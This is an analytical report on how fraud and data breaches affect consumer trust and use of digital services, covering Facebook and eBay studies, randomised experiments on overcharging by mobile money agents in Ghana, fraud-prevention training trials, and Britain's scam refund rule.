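Relative to other users, the victims' trust in Facebook fell by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, their intention to keep using it fell by 0.24, and their feeling that Facebook had broken its obligations to them rose by 0.58. The last difference arose mainly because the other users became less upset over the two weeks, while the victims stayed about as upset as before. Six months later, 183 of the participants, including 52 victims, answered again, and there were no statistically reliable differences between the groups.

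Victims' attitudes almost returned to their original levels, according to the University of Mannheim's summary, but the survey that measured those levels took place weeks after the scandal broke, when both groups may already have trusted Facebook less. The victims went back to feeling much like the other group, which rated its trust at about 3.6 out of 7. The six-month results are also imprecise because only 52 victims were left. The estimated gap in feeling that Facebook had broken its side of the bargain was still 0.31, with a standard error of 0.24, which is consistent with either a full recovery or almost none.

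In an experiment on why attitudes recover, 653 people imagined that they belonged to a fictitious network, SocialNet, which had just leaked their data. Some read that nearly all their friends were only on SocialNet, which would make it hard to leave, and others that their friends were spread over several networks. People in the first group were more willing to stay, by 1.21 points out of 7, and said they trusted the network more, by 0.45 points. They also reported more inner conflict. In a second survey a few days later, the people who could easily leave felt less violated than before, while those who would find it hard to leave felt about the same.

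The researchers suggest that people who notice they are still using a service conclude that they can't mind it very much. That fits the results, but the network was imaginary, and the "six months" that some participants had to imagine between the surveys were really about ten days. Sabherwal (2026) warns companies in *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* that people may keep using a service because leaving is burdensome, so their staying doesn't prove that their confidence has returned.

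### People who lost money

The people in all these studies had reason to worry, but very few had been cheated. Under the counting model, a leaked password or a newspaper story is weak evidence about the next payment, and the customer's own tally still contains only good payments. She should therefore barely react, and most customers in the studies barely did. We can learn little from these studies about customers who have lost their own money. Greene and Stavins cite research in which consumers responded when a breach exposed their own data but not when they only heard about breaches in the news.

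Alashwali, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud*, surveyed 150 Americans who had suffered card fraud in the previous three years. The researchers asked whether the fraud had affected their finances, their psychological state and their trust in making financial transactions, at the time and on the day of the survey. The table shows the share who reported at least some negative effect.

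| Effect | At the time | Day of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 46.7% | 14.7% |
| Psychological | 74.0% | 35.3% |
| Trust in making transactions | 72.7% | 54.7% |

Trust recovered least. The number of people with financial effects fell by more than two-thirds, the number with psychological effects by about half, and the number with damaged trust by a quarter.

More than 80% of the victims had lost $500 or less, and 109 of the 129 who reported the fraud to their bank or card issuer said they got all their money back. The size of the loss made little difference to trust. Among people who lost $100 or less, 70% said the fraud had damaged their trust at the time, compared with 74% of those who lost more.

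One reason may be that victims rarely learned what had gone wrong. Only 22 of the 129 said they had received a full explanation, and 63 had received none. Someone who doesn't know how a thief got her card number can't tell whether it could happen again, even if the bank has fixed the problem.

Only ten of the 150 people Alashwali and colleagues surveyed switched to another bank or card issuer. Instead, about 69% now checked their statements regularly, and 62% said they were more careful when they paid. In a survey reported by the trade publication PYMNTS in *A Third of Consumers Have Been Victimized by Credit Card Fraud*, 5.2% of victims changed banks, while 42% asked the same bank for a new card.

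The survey has no comparison group, so some of these people may have distrusted payments before the fraud. They also had to recall how they felt up to three years earlier. Like Houtti and colleagues, the researchers recruited online, so they probably missed people who had given up on the internet, which would make the real damage worse than the survey suggests.

*The ripples of scams*, by Strange, Leader and Niblett, looks for changes in how scam victims in Britain shop. Their employer, the consumer organisation Which?, commissioned a survey of 8,359 adults in August and September 2025. About 14% had been scammed in the past year, and 29% had either been scammed or seen it happen to a close friend or relative. The most common scam was buying something online that was fake or never arrived, with a median loss of about £50.

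Among people with some experience of scams, 73% said safety was their main reason for shopping with well-known companies, compared with 59% of everyone else. They were also more likely to use a third-party payment service such as PayPal (86% against 78%), ask family or friends for advice (59% against 49%) and consult review sites (55% against 46%). Which? also spent five days questioning 29 people with experience of scams, and the most common theme was moving towards retailers they already knew. One young victim of a purchase scam used to hunt for bargains on unfamiliar sites and now avoids the sellers that Google suggests. Another participant had left Facebook.

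These habits don't always make people safer. Scammers can fake reviews, and paying through a third party can make it harder to get money back than paying directly with a credit card. The new caution also hurts honest businesses that aren't yet known, much as honest newcomers in Tirole's model suffer for what their predecessors did.

It's hard to say how much of this the scams caused. People with experience of scams were more likely to be aged 18 to 34 and to get their news from Facebook, and heavy internet users probably consult more reviews and use PayPal more anyway. The preference for familiar companies is harder to explain this way, because one would expect confident internet users to be more adventurous. Strange and colleagues say their findings suggest possible trends and need further investigation.

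### One bad seller and the whole marketplace

In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) used eBay's records to track what buyers did after a poor purchase. They followed 935,326 people who opened an account in 2011 and bought something within 30 days. The data run until May 2014 and cover 15.4 million purchases from 1.9 million sellers.

eBay's public ratings were little help in identifying bad sellers. A seller's score was the percentage of its ratings that were positive, and the median score was 100%. A seller with 98% was in the bottom tenth. Buyers opened formal disputes over more than 1% of purchases but left negative ratings on only 0.39%, even though a dispute takes more effort. Some buyers had reason not to leave bad ratings, because sellers could see who had left them and occasionally harassed those buyers.

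Nosko and Tadelis therefore treated a missing rating as a bad sign. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, so that both show 99%. If one made 120 sales and the other 150, the first has positive ratings on 82.5% of sales and the second on only 66%. eBay didn't show buyers a seller's total sales, so they couldn't work out this share of sales or use it to choose sellers. Buyers were more likely to leave a negative rating, give low marks or open a dispute after buying from a seller with a low share of positively rated sales.

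Buyers who happened to buy from a seller in the top quarter of the hidden scores were about 4 percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than those who bought from a seller in the bottom quarter. They were only about 2 points more likely to return to the same seller. A poor seller therefore loses some repeat business, but much of the loss falls on other sellers, whom the disappointed buyer never tries. Poor sellers have too little reason to improve, and eBay has too little information to catch them, since buyers may leave without complaining.

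New buyers reacted most. The effect of a seller's hidden score on whether the buyer returned was strongest at the buyer's third purchase, and more than 15 times as strong there as after the thousandth. The counting model predicts this pattern. (The effect was smaller at the first and second purchases, which Nosko and Tadelis put down to people who came for a single item and never meant to return.)

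Sellers with low hidden scores might attract customers who were going to leave anyway, so Nosko and Tadelis also ran a randomised experiment. Between 14 December 2011 and 2 January 2012, eBay ranked sellers with better hidden scores higher in search results for about a tenth of its American traffic. Of the people who saw the new ranking, 61.85% bought again within 180 days, compared with 61.55% of those who saw the usual one. Adjusting for buyers' earlier behaviour reduces the difference from 0.3 to 0.1 percentage points, but it remains statistically significant.

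The effect was so small partly because the average hidden score of the sellers people bought from rose only slightly, from 61.6% to 62.3%. Nosko and Tadelis couldn't raise it more because they had limited control over how much weight eBay gave the score. In proportion to that change, the adjusted estimate closely matches the result from the records. People who had made four purchases or fewer before the experiment became more likely to return, by about a quarter of a point, while those with 60 or more hardly changed. The new ranking steered people towards better sellers without reducing sales during the experiment.

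Most bad purchases on eBay involve ordinary problems, such as late delivery or an item in worse condition than its photos suggested, rather than fraud. If these problems drive new buyers away from the whole marketplace, fraud would probably drive away more, though Nosko and Tadelis did not measure its effect separately.

### How totals recover without the victims

A company's total payments can recover after a fraud even if the victims never return to their earlier use, because new customers can make up the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payment service has 100,000 customers who each make 10 payments a month, or one million in all, and that new customers add another 10,000 payments every month. Thieves then defraud 3,000 of the customers. The victims permanently halve their use, while the other customers, having read the news, each make one fewer payment that month.

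In the month of the fraud, the victims make 15,000 fewer payments and the other customers 97,000 fewer, so the total falls to 898,000. The next month the other customers are back to normal, two months of growth have added 20,000 payments, and the total is 1,005,000. The service's chart shows a sharp dip and a full recovery within a month, even though the 3,000 victims are still making half as many payments as before.

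Most of the dip came from people who lost nothing, because they far outnumber the victims. Their reaction also fades. A study of total use therefore mainly measures how quickly unharmed customers calm down. A finding that they do so in a day or in three months can be correct and still be no evidence of how victims react.

Even if every fraud victim stops using their card, total card use may fall only slightly. Criminals copied about 0.3% of Dutch debit cards in 2009, and Kosse estimated that card payments had been growing by 0.027% a day over the preceding years. If all those cardholders had used their cards as much as the average person and then stopped permanently, growth at that rate would have made up for the lost payments in about 11 days.

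The loss of newcomers is just as easy to miss. Fewer than 5% of the eBay buyers in Nosko and Tadelis's records ever reached 100 purchases, but purchases from the hundredth onwards made up almost a third of the total. A new buyer who leaves after a bad third purchase barely reduces that month's sales. The loss comes later, because some of those who leave would have become heavy buyers, and sales charts don't show the purchases they would have made.

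Payment totals also don't capture partial withdrawal, because a victim who moves her spending from unknown sellers to a large retailer still makes as many payments as before.

Comparing victims with similar customers who weren't cheated would reveal much of this, provided the researchers keep counting people who closed their accounts. If they look only at active customers, the victims who left drop out of the average, and the rest look as if they have recovered. Those who left are also the least likely to return on their own, because they are in the learning trap.

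## Fraud in mobile money and what restored confidence in agents

Researchers can usually only observe what customers do after a breach or a day of bad news. In mobile money, they have also run experiments that reduced cheating in some villages but not others, and measured trust and use separately. Most of these experiments concern the shopkeepers who act as agents. Agents tend to cheat steadily, a little at a time, so the results show what happens to trust that has been low for years and might not apply to trust that collapsed recently.

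### Where users lose money

An agent can charge more than the official fee. In Ghana in 2019, the fee was 0.50 cedis for transactions of up to 50 cedis, 1% between 50 and 1,000 cedis, and 10 cedis above that. The fee for sending 200 cedis was therefore 2 cedis, but an agent could ask for 3 and keep the difference. Customers are most exposed when they pay cash and the agent sends the money from somebody else's account, because they don't check anything on their own phones.

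Other thieves never meet the victim. A caller may pretend to work for the mobile money company and ask for her PIN or persuade her to send the money herself. A thief can also get the phone company to move her number to a SIM card he holds. He then receives her messages and, if he has her PIN, can empty her account. Employees of the mobile money company can steal from accounts directly or sell customers' details.

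Victims may find it hard to tell an insider from a well-informed stranger. According to Graphic Online's *When transparency becomes risk*, fraudsters in Ghana study the payment appeals, donation screenshots and mobile money numbers that people post publicly, and use them to sound as if they have inside knowledge. Someone who gets such a call could reasonably conclude that the mobile money company's staff had leaked her records, and stop trusting the company over a leak that never happened.

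### How common it is

Francis Annan, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, measures overcharging by sending trained local people to make real transactions with agents in cash and comparing what they pay with the official fee. In eastern Ghana in 2019, agents overcharged on 22% of 663 transactions. The average overcharge was 3.3 cedis (about $0.65), or 82% of the official fee. Annan put the figure at one in four in *Gender and Financial Misconduct* (2022), and he found more than 30% in a different set of villages in 2023. His auditors didn't ask for the same mix of transactions each time, so overcharging may not have risen.

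In an interview for VoxDev's *Mobile money in Ghana* (2025), Annan said that agents were much more likely to cheat female auditors, especially when the agent was also a woman. One of his explanations is that people wrongly assume female agents are more honest, which makes it easier for those agents to cheat.

The share of people who report fraud by mobile money agents varies widely between countries. In 2021, the non-profit research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action found that 31% of Ugandans but only 3% of Kenyans said an agent had defrauded them (*The Impact of Anonymous Ratings on Consumer Fears of Fraud*). Respondents can only report the cheating they noticed, though, and customers who don't know the official fees won't notice much of it.

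Scams by strangers are rarer but cost far more each time. Bird and Mazer (2026), in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, cite a 2025 IPA survey in which between 61% and 86% of digital finance users in East African countries said someone had tried to scam them in the past year. In Uganda, 61% had been targets and 9% had lost money, an average of $22. These figures are survey estimates, not regulators' counts.

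### Why honesty didn't pay

Before his main experiment, Annan surveyed 1,921 customers and 333 agents in 130 Ghanaian villages and small towns. About 62% of customers said they distrusted agents, and 81% of the agents he asked considered a good reputation important. When he tested both groups on the official fees for two transactions, the typical customer was right 42% of the time and the typical agent 80%.

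A customer who doesn't know the official fee can't tell an honest agent from one who overcharges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official fee is 1 cedi, and one agent charges 1 while another charges 1.50. A customer who has only used the second agent thinks 1.50 is the price, and a customer of the first may suspect that 1 is already too much. The honest agent earns half a cedi less on every transaction and gains no reputation for honesty. Annan compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody cheated, but each person gains by cheating.

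He also argues that customers were too suspicious, because 59% believed that agents had overcharged them when the true rate was 22%. But the 59% is a share of customers and the 22% is a share of transactions. If agents overcharge on 22% of transactions at random, a customer who has made four transactions has a 63% chance of having been overcharged at least once (1 − 0.78⁴). So 59% could be accurate, or even too low. In his later study, only 21% of customers in the comparison villages thought they had been overcharged on their last transaction, while agents there overcharged his auditors 37% of the time.

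It's clearer that customers suspected the wrong agents. In the villages where Annan did not intervene, customers were about 20 percentage points *less* likely to suspect overcharging if auditors had found it there. Agents who charged the correct fees were not trusted more for it, and may have been trusted less.

### Annan's experiment

Annan (2025), in *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, tested whether information could fix this. Except for the headline result, the figures here come from the tables in Annan's 2023 working paper of the same title. The text of that working paper gives slightly different numbers in places.

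He picked one agent at random in each of the 130 villages, along with households living nearby, which made 130 agents and 990 customers. He then assigned the villages at random to four groups:

- In 31 villages, customers learned the official fees for common transactions.
- In 32 villages, customers got a free phone number for reporting agents who cheated.
- In 35 villages, customers got both.
- In 32 villages, customers got a visit from the researchers but neither kind of information.

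This 2×2 design, in which each of two treatments is either present or absent, shows what each does alone and whether they work better together.

The researchers visited three times between October and December 2019. They left printed copies and asked customers to repeat what they had learned. Right after each customer visit, they gave the agent the same information. This mattered because an agent has no reason to change unless he knows his customers can now catch him. An agent whom customers reported could get a warning or lose his licence.

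The researchers surveyed customers by phone in May 2020 and sent auditors back in August, about eight months after the last visit. They assigned the auditors to different agents from the first round so that the agents wouldn't recognise the auditors.

Agents in the comparison villages overcharged on 29% of transactions. Information of any kind cut this by 21 percentage points, or 72%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 38 points, so it is much clearer that overcharging fell than by how much. The average overcharge, counting transactions with no overcharge as zero, fell from 0.78 cedis to about 0.23.

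| | Comparison villages | Official fees | Phone number | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions overcharged | 29% | −18 points | −22 points | −21 points |
| Customers who think agents are honest | 31% | +11 points | −5 points | +13 points |
| Value of transactions per week | – | +26% | +59% | +54% |
| Customers who saved on their phones last month | 62% | +5 points | +4 points | +13 points |

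The percentages for transaction value are approximate. Several of the smaller effects in the table, including the −5 and the +26%, are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Less cheating, more use, and not much more trust

The phone number alone worked as well as anything else at stopping agents from cheating. Customers in those villages used mobile money a lot more but didn't think agents were any more honest. Customers who learned the official fees did think better of agents, but the increase in their use of mobile money was too small to tell apart from chance.

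One explanation is that transactions became cheaper. Annan estimates that the total cost of a typical transaction, including the overcharge, fell by about 40%, and people buy more of something when its price falls, whether or not they trust the seller. Another is that customers risk less by using an agent if they can report a bad one, much as a refund kept the customer in the counting model paying without changing her opinion of the app. Annan attributes about 55% of the programme's effect to correcting customers' beliefs and 45% to lower prices. The results from villages that got only the phone number don't fit that split very well, but the estimates for single groups are too imprecise to rule it out.

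Customers' trust became more accurate. Information cut suspicion by 28 points where the auditors had found no cheating and barely changed it where they had found cheating. This is what honest agents need, because their customers are the ones who stop worrying. But even with both kinds of information, only about 44% of customers thought agents were honest, though agents in those villages now overcharged on only about 8% of transactions.

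Agents' mobile money sales rose by 437 cedis a day, or 55%. Annan calculates that this made up for the income agents lost from overcharging, with the average agent's mobile money earnings going from about 13.60 cedis a day to 13.75. That assumes agents keep the whole official fee, but he reports in his later study that they keep about 40% and the company takes the rest. On that split, with his other figures unchanged, earnings would have fallen from 8.80 cedis a day to 6.25.

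Agents probably still gained overall, because most of them also run a shop. Their sales of other goods rose by an average of 133 cedis a day. At the 26% profit margin that Annan later found among small shops, that is about 35 cedis of profit a day, far more than they lost on fees. An agent with nothing else to sell would have much less reason to stay honest, and Annan found that cheating fell mainly among agents who also sold other things.

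Other agents in the same villages, whom the researchers had not approached, also cheated less. The working paper reports an improvement of 22 points among them. *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*, a summary by the MIT-based research network J-PAL, reports 15. Either is a large effect for a programme that cost about $4 per person.

### More agents to choose from

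Competition may discipline agents whom customers can't easily judge. *Randomized Entry* (Annan, 2025) tested this in 136 other Ghanaian localities, which had four or five agents each. MTN, which dominates mobile money in Ghana, had stopped accepting new agents, but Annan persuaded it and a smaller provider, GCB, to let him add some at random. A third of the localities got no new agent, a third got one and a third got three. The new agents were all existing shopkeepers.

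In April 2024, about six months after Annan finished signing up the new agents, agents overcharged on about 20% of transactions in localities with newcomers, compared with 37% elsewhere. The newcomers cheated least, but the established agents also improved, by 14 percentage points. Annan suggests in the VoxDev interview that shopkeepers have more to lose, since a customer who feels cheated over a transfer may also stop buying rice from them.

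Customers noticed, and the share who thought they had been overcharged on their last transaction fell by 14 percentage points from 21%. But their trust didn't detectably rise. Annan measured it by asking people and by having them play the trust game with an anonymous local agent, to whom they could send any part of 40 cedis. Customers sent about 25 cedis in the comparison localities and 1.5 more where new agents had arrived, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both customers and agents had predicted that trust would nearly double.

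Trust may have improved. The survey estimate was a rise of 9 points from a base of 51%, with a margin of error wide enough to include either no change or a rise of 20 points. Only 62% of the people invited to the second round of the trust game took part. But if trust did improve, it improved much less than behaviour did, as in the earlier experiment. One possible reason, illustrated by the worked example of the counting model, is that people who remember years of overcharging need many honest transactions to outweigh it, and someone who visits an agent every week or two doesn't have enough of them in less than a year.

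### Ratings for agents nobody knows

Reviews could spare customers that slow learning by letting them draw on other customers' experience. IPA's pilot study tested this with 2,000 mobile money users, three-quarters in rural Kenya and the rest in Ugandan towns. Each user chose a preferred agent from a list with names and photographs. The researchers then offered users a bonus of 50 Kenyan shillings ($0.44) to visit that agent, or 70 shillings ($0.62) to visit one they didn't know.

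With no information about the unknown agent, 57% of participants gave up the extra 20 shillings and went to the agent they knew. When participants saw a customer review of the unknown agent before choosing, written after a mystery shopper's visit, they were 16 percentage points more likely to choose him. The effect was 18 points in Kenya and 9 in Uganda, where far more people report that agents have cheated them.

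It made no significant difference whether the review used stars or words, came from one customer or five, or carried a name. That is encouraging for anyone building a cheap rating system, but if one anonymous review persuades people about as well as five, a dishonest agent may need only one fake review. The pilot also used mystery shoppers, who had no reason to hold back criticism. Real customers might hold back, as eBay's buyers did when sellers could see who had rated them.

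The study measured a single choice with 20 shillings at stake. Some people may have preferred the agent they knew because his shop was closer or they liked him, so the 57% figure is not a pure measure of fear.

### Teaching customers to handle fraud

None of this helps against a stranger on the phone, so researchers have also tried training customers. The largest trial, in Uganda, included 27,162 mobile money users. Bird and Mazer gave half of them access to a free audio game that runs on any basic phone. Players follow Sarah and Robert, who run a small business, through a call asking for a PIN, an impersonator from the mobile money company and a fake prize. They press keys to decide what the couple should do and hear what happens next. The game teaches players to handle every scam the same way, by stopping, checking through a trusted channel, and then acting.

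Six to nine months after the training, 5.7% of trained users said they had lost money to fraud in the previous six months, compared with 7.1% of the others, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's article *What Uganda's IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*. Among women, the figure fell from 8.3% to 5.7%. Bird and Mazer describe the overall result as losing "20% less money", but the 20% matches the fall in the share of people who lost any money, which doesn't measure how much they lost.

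Trained users were also 5.3 percentage points more likely to say the platform felt safer and 2.9 points more likely to save through mobile money. IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud* reports more trust in Airtel, the phone company that carried the game. This is the best evidence in mobile money of fraud, trust and use all improving together. Most of it is self-reported, but records from Uganda's communications regulator show that trained users who also got text reminders filed more fraud complaints. The texts did not help people who hadn't played the game.

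Training can also raise trust without making people better at spotting fraud. IPA's *Evaluating Digital Fraud Prevention Methods for Small Businesses in Nigeria* tested warnings of varying detail on some of 780 small business owners, all of whom then sorted 20 messages into real and fake. The training didn't improve overall accuracy. Owners who got the most detailed version caught slightly more of the fakes but were 8% less accurate on the real messages. Yet trained owners were more confident in their answers, trusted digital payments 7–10% more, and were 7% more likely to use mobile banking.

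The Nigerian training brought customers back to a service that was as dangerous as before, and made them more confident at spotting fraud but no better at it. A company that looked only at trust and use would still call the training a success. The Ugandan game may have done better because players practised decisions instead of reading about warning signs. But the Ugandan trial measured losses over months, while the Nigerian trial used a test with invented messages, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of training is better.

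A trial in rural Ghana suggests that customers' confidence in themselves matters separately from their trust in the service. Riley, Shonchoy and Osei (2025, *Incentives and endorsement for technology adoption*) worked with 400 women in 115 microfinance groups, whose members could use their phones to pay into a bank account. Some women got a small payment for trying this. Others got the same payment, and their group leader also received training and a reward for each member who tried it.

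During the month of the payments, 10% of women with no encouragement used the service. The payment alone raised use by 15 percentage points, and the payment plus a trained leader raised it by 27. Six months later, use in the groups with trained leaders was still double that of the comparison groups. Women in those groups felt more able to deal with fraud, but their trust in the service didn't change, because it was already 4.84 out of 5. The 62% of Ghanaian customers who told Annan they felt distrust were talking about agents. People can trust a service and still avoid it because they doubt they could spot a trick.

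IPA's *The Impact of Fraud Training on the Take-up of Mobile Banking Services*, an early description of the same trial, mentions another group that would get training specifically on fraud. Riley and colleagues describe only two treatment groups, so the trial can't show what fraud training would have added.

### Customers who stay but hold back

Very few people in these studies had given up on mobile money, but they protected themselves in smaller ways. In Annan's 2019 census, 95% of customers used it, although 62% distrusted agents.

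Customers can protect themselves by using only agents they know, as 57% of the people in the ratings pilot did. In Annan's 2019 study, about 30% of customers had made their last transaction with a friend or relative. This may well be sensible, since an agent is probably less likely to cheat someone close to him. But it fails when the familiar agent is closed or has run out of cash. It also leaves honest newcomers without customers, as in Tirole's model of collective reputation.

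Customers can also keep less money on their phones, though the evidence for this is indirect. When Annan's programme reduced cheating, the share of customers who had saved on their phones in the past month rose by 7.5 percentage points, and saving also rose among the trained users in Uganda. Both increases suggest that some people had been saving less because they feared being cheated. But customers in Ghana pay agents a fee to withdraw savings, so lower charges would also have made saving more attractive to people who had never been afraid.

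Low activity alone is a poor sign of distrust, because people with little money also make few transactions. In the second Ghanaian study, Annan reads the small number of transactions per customer as a sign of limited trust. Barasa et al. (2026), in *Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use*, plan to test the link directly with an online experiment in Kenya that changes participants' beliefs about how common fraud is. They registered the experiment in July 2026 and have not yet reported results.

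The 2025 campaign against Airtel Money in Uganda is even harder to interpret, because social media posts are weak evidence of what customers did. One angry person can post many times, people who announce that they are leaving may stay, and those who quietly move their savings out don't post. Only account records, including both balances and numbers of active customers, could show how many people withdrew.

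### What the companies did

Annan's programme would have been profitable for the mobile money company, which earns a share of every fee, yet the company hadn't already run anything similar. He asked 29 of its managers to predict the effects, and most expected none. They also overestimated the cost of information campaigns in rural areas. Judging by the second experiment, MTN's ban on new agents was a similar mistake, because it protected established agents from the kind of competition that made them behave better.

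MTN Ghana's agent audits of April 2026 bring the company closer to what Annan's auditors did. His results give some reason to expect agents who fear inspection to overcharge less, but less reason to expect customers to trust them more, since villages with only a reporting number had much less cheating and no higher trust. To learn whether trust rises, MTN would have to survey customers before and after the audits, ideally including some districts that the auditors haven't reached yet. Telling customers the official fees at the same time would probably help, because they could then check what they are charged. MTN's rule that customers must show identification to withdraw cash is aimed at thieves and doesn't stop agents from overcharging.

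## Refunds, liability and finding the culprit

Mobile money users normally bear the loss when a scammer tricks them into sending money. British bank customers in the same position can now usually get their money back, and their bank splits the cost of the refund with the firm that received the payment.

A refund rule can restore trust in two ways. It reduces the victim's loss, which in the worked example kept a cheated customer paying even though her opinion of the app hadn't improved. It also gives the firms that pay refunds a reason to stop the fraud, which may make the service safer for everyone. Refunds can only reassure people who expect to get one, but banks will try to cut their refund bills even if no customer has heard of the rule.

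How hard banks try to stop fraud depends on how much of the loss they bear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves use accounts at one bank to collect £1 million a year from customers of other banks, and that the bank could buy a monitoring system that would stop half of this. If the bank owes the victims nothing, it saves nothing by buying the system. If it must pay half of every refund, the system saves it £250,000 a year and saves the other banks the same amount. It would then pay £200,000 a year for the system but not £300,000, even though the banks together would save £500,000. Splitting refunds gives both sides a reason to prevent fraud, but a weaker one than either would have if it paid the full amount.

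### Britain's refund rule

Before October 2024, a British victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on her bank. Many large banks had followed a voluntary refund code since 2019. In 2023 they refunded 68% of their customers' losses to authorised fraud, while firms outside the code refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics. The 17% excludes TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

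Since 7 October 2024 the rule has applied to almost every firm that offers payment accounts. It protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities who pay by Faster Payments or by CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. The victim's bank must normally refund up to £85,000 per claim within five business days, and more than 99% of refundable claims are below that cap. The bank may deduct up to £100, and the firm that received the money owes half of the refund.

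The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, transfers between a customer's own accounts, or disputes with a genuine seller over quality. A bank can also refuse a customer who didn't take enough care, for example by ignoring a specific warning or failing to report the scam promptly. But it can't refuse on those grounds, or withhold the £100, if the customer's vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself.

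Victims must also report the scam within 13 months, which could exclude many victims of investment scams. Frontier Economics cites figures from Refundee, a company that represents fraud victims, which suggest that its investment-scam clients took as long as 18 months on average to report. But people who hire a company to pursue a claim may be unusually slow to report.

The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. The regulator's own figures are much higher. In its announcement for the rule's first anniversary, the Payment Systems Regulator (2025) said that victims had got back 88% of the money they claimed, and in 2026 it put the figure for claims within the rule's scope at 97%. The higher figures leave out losses that the rule doesn't cover, while the 65% includes most of them. None of the three figures includes scams that victims never reported.

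Refunds still vary between firms, from 21% of losses to 94%. Some of this variation comes from how firms record claims, but they also judge customers differently. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer hadn't been careful enough, while others never used that exception. Firms classed from 2% to 38% of claimants as vulnerable. The regulator planned to consult before the end of 2026 on making firms more consistent.

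### Whether fraud fell

Frontier Economics estimates that thieves took about 21% less through Faster Payments scams in the rule's first year than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. It used April to December 2023 for comparison because firms were already preparing for the rule in 2024, and it adjusted for a yearly summer peak. To make recent months comparable with older ones, it counted only scams that victims had reported within six months, which leaves out many investment scams.

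Losses per £1 million sent also fell, from £181 to £116. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month. It rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of small scams such as fake goods for sale.

Frontier Economics had no control group, so its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the most fraud improved most. The five firms that received the most stolen money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. We would expect this if the rule worked, because the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose from paying for it.

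Some of this would probably have happened anyway. A firm with an unusually bad year will often do better the next, and a firm with very little fraud has little to cut. Among the five firms with the lowest rates, changes in fraud sent by their customers ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise, which suggests a lot of random variation. But the falls at the worst firms were very large, and firms also gave the rule some of the credit. A firm that hadn't joined the voluntary code described a review led by its chief executive and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. Firms that had joined the code mostly said that the rule had sped up work they already planned, particularly on mule accounts.

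Some thieves seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Personal customers' losses to scams paid abroad were roughly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. That increase is more than half the size of the fall in domestic scam losses. Frontier Economics couldn't tell how much of the increase the rule caused, but most of the firms and other organisations it interviewed believed fraudsters were changing their tactics. Losses on payments to crypto exchanges grew even more, but they were growing before the rule was final, and the domestic total already includes many of those losses.

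Firms also spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a gain of £17–29 million. If the rule caused all of the increase in scams paid abroad, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. That range includes an £18 million reduction in scams that take longer to surface, which Frontier Economics assumes fell at the same rate. Frontier still expects that the rule's benefits exceeded its costs, because fraud would probably have grown without it. That is a reasonable guess, but one year of data can't confirm it.

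Frontier Economics didn't directly measure whether the rule made people more confident. Only 24% of consumers knew about it, so the prospect of a refund can't have reassured most people. In its first year, the rule seems to have mainly affected the banks.

### Whether refunds pay for scams

Critics say refund rules cover losses from scams instead of stopping them. Victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims, so the thief usually keeps the money. Customers who expect a refund may also take less care, and dishonest ones may report scams that never happened. In research the regulator published in June 2025, most people were reassured to hear about the rule, but a minority feared that fraudsters would learn to exploit it or that customers would become less careful, according to MLex's *Very few consumers are aware of UK fraud-reimbursement rules, regulator finds* (2025).

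Frontier Economics concludes that the total cost of refunds was about the same in the first year of the rule as before it. For every £100 that thieves took before the rule, they took about £79 afterwards. Firms' refunds fell from £54 to about £51, and victims' losses fell from £46 to £28.

It also found no evidence that customers had become more careless. Firms refused about 3% of claims by value because the customer hadn't been careful enough, and 0.5% because they concluded that the customer had invented the scam. These figures are weak evidence, though, because firms said the carelessness exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, and a few suspected more invented claims than they could prove.

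About three-quarters of consumers didn't know about the refund protection, so it can't have made them careless. That could change as more people hear about it. The regulator often points out that 65% of refunded victims say they have become more vigilant, but this is weaker evidence, because people who have just been scammed would probably say that with or without a refund.

A stronger objection is that the rule makes the wrong companies pay, or at least leaves out some that should. About 69% of British authorised fraud cases start on online platforms, but these cases account for only 30% of the money lost. Phone calls and texts account for 12% of cases and 31% of the money. Banks can stop a payment but can't take down a fake advertisement, and the companies that can take it down pay none of the refund.

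### Other ways to share the loss

Singapore makes phone companies pay for some phishing losses. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, banks and phone companies each have specific duties. For example, banks must alert customers to outgoing payments in real time, and phone companies must filter out texts that contain known malicious links. When a thief uses a phishing message to get a customer's login details and empties her account, the bank bears the loss if it failed in any of its duties. If the bank met all its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

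The framework doesn't cover victims who made the payment themselves, such as people caught by investment or romance scams. These victims are the main group the British rule protects. The framework also gives customers less reason for confidence, because they can't know in advance whether their bank will have neglected a duty. It avoids much of the worry about careless customers, but it gives a firm that has met every listed duty no financial reason to do more.

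The European Union has chosen something in between. In November 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on rules that would require a bank to refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank, if they told the bank and the police. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate the banks that refunded the victims, which partly answers the British critics. The agreement includes a long transition period, so EU customers who were tricked into making a transfer still had no general right to a refund in 2026.

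### What refunded victims think

In August 2025 Britain's Payment Systems Regulator surveyed 506 people who said they had fallen for authorised fraud since November 2024, most of whom had lost less than £200. Half of those who got a refund said they now trusted their bank more than before the fraud, compared with 32% of those who got nothing.

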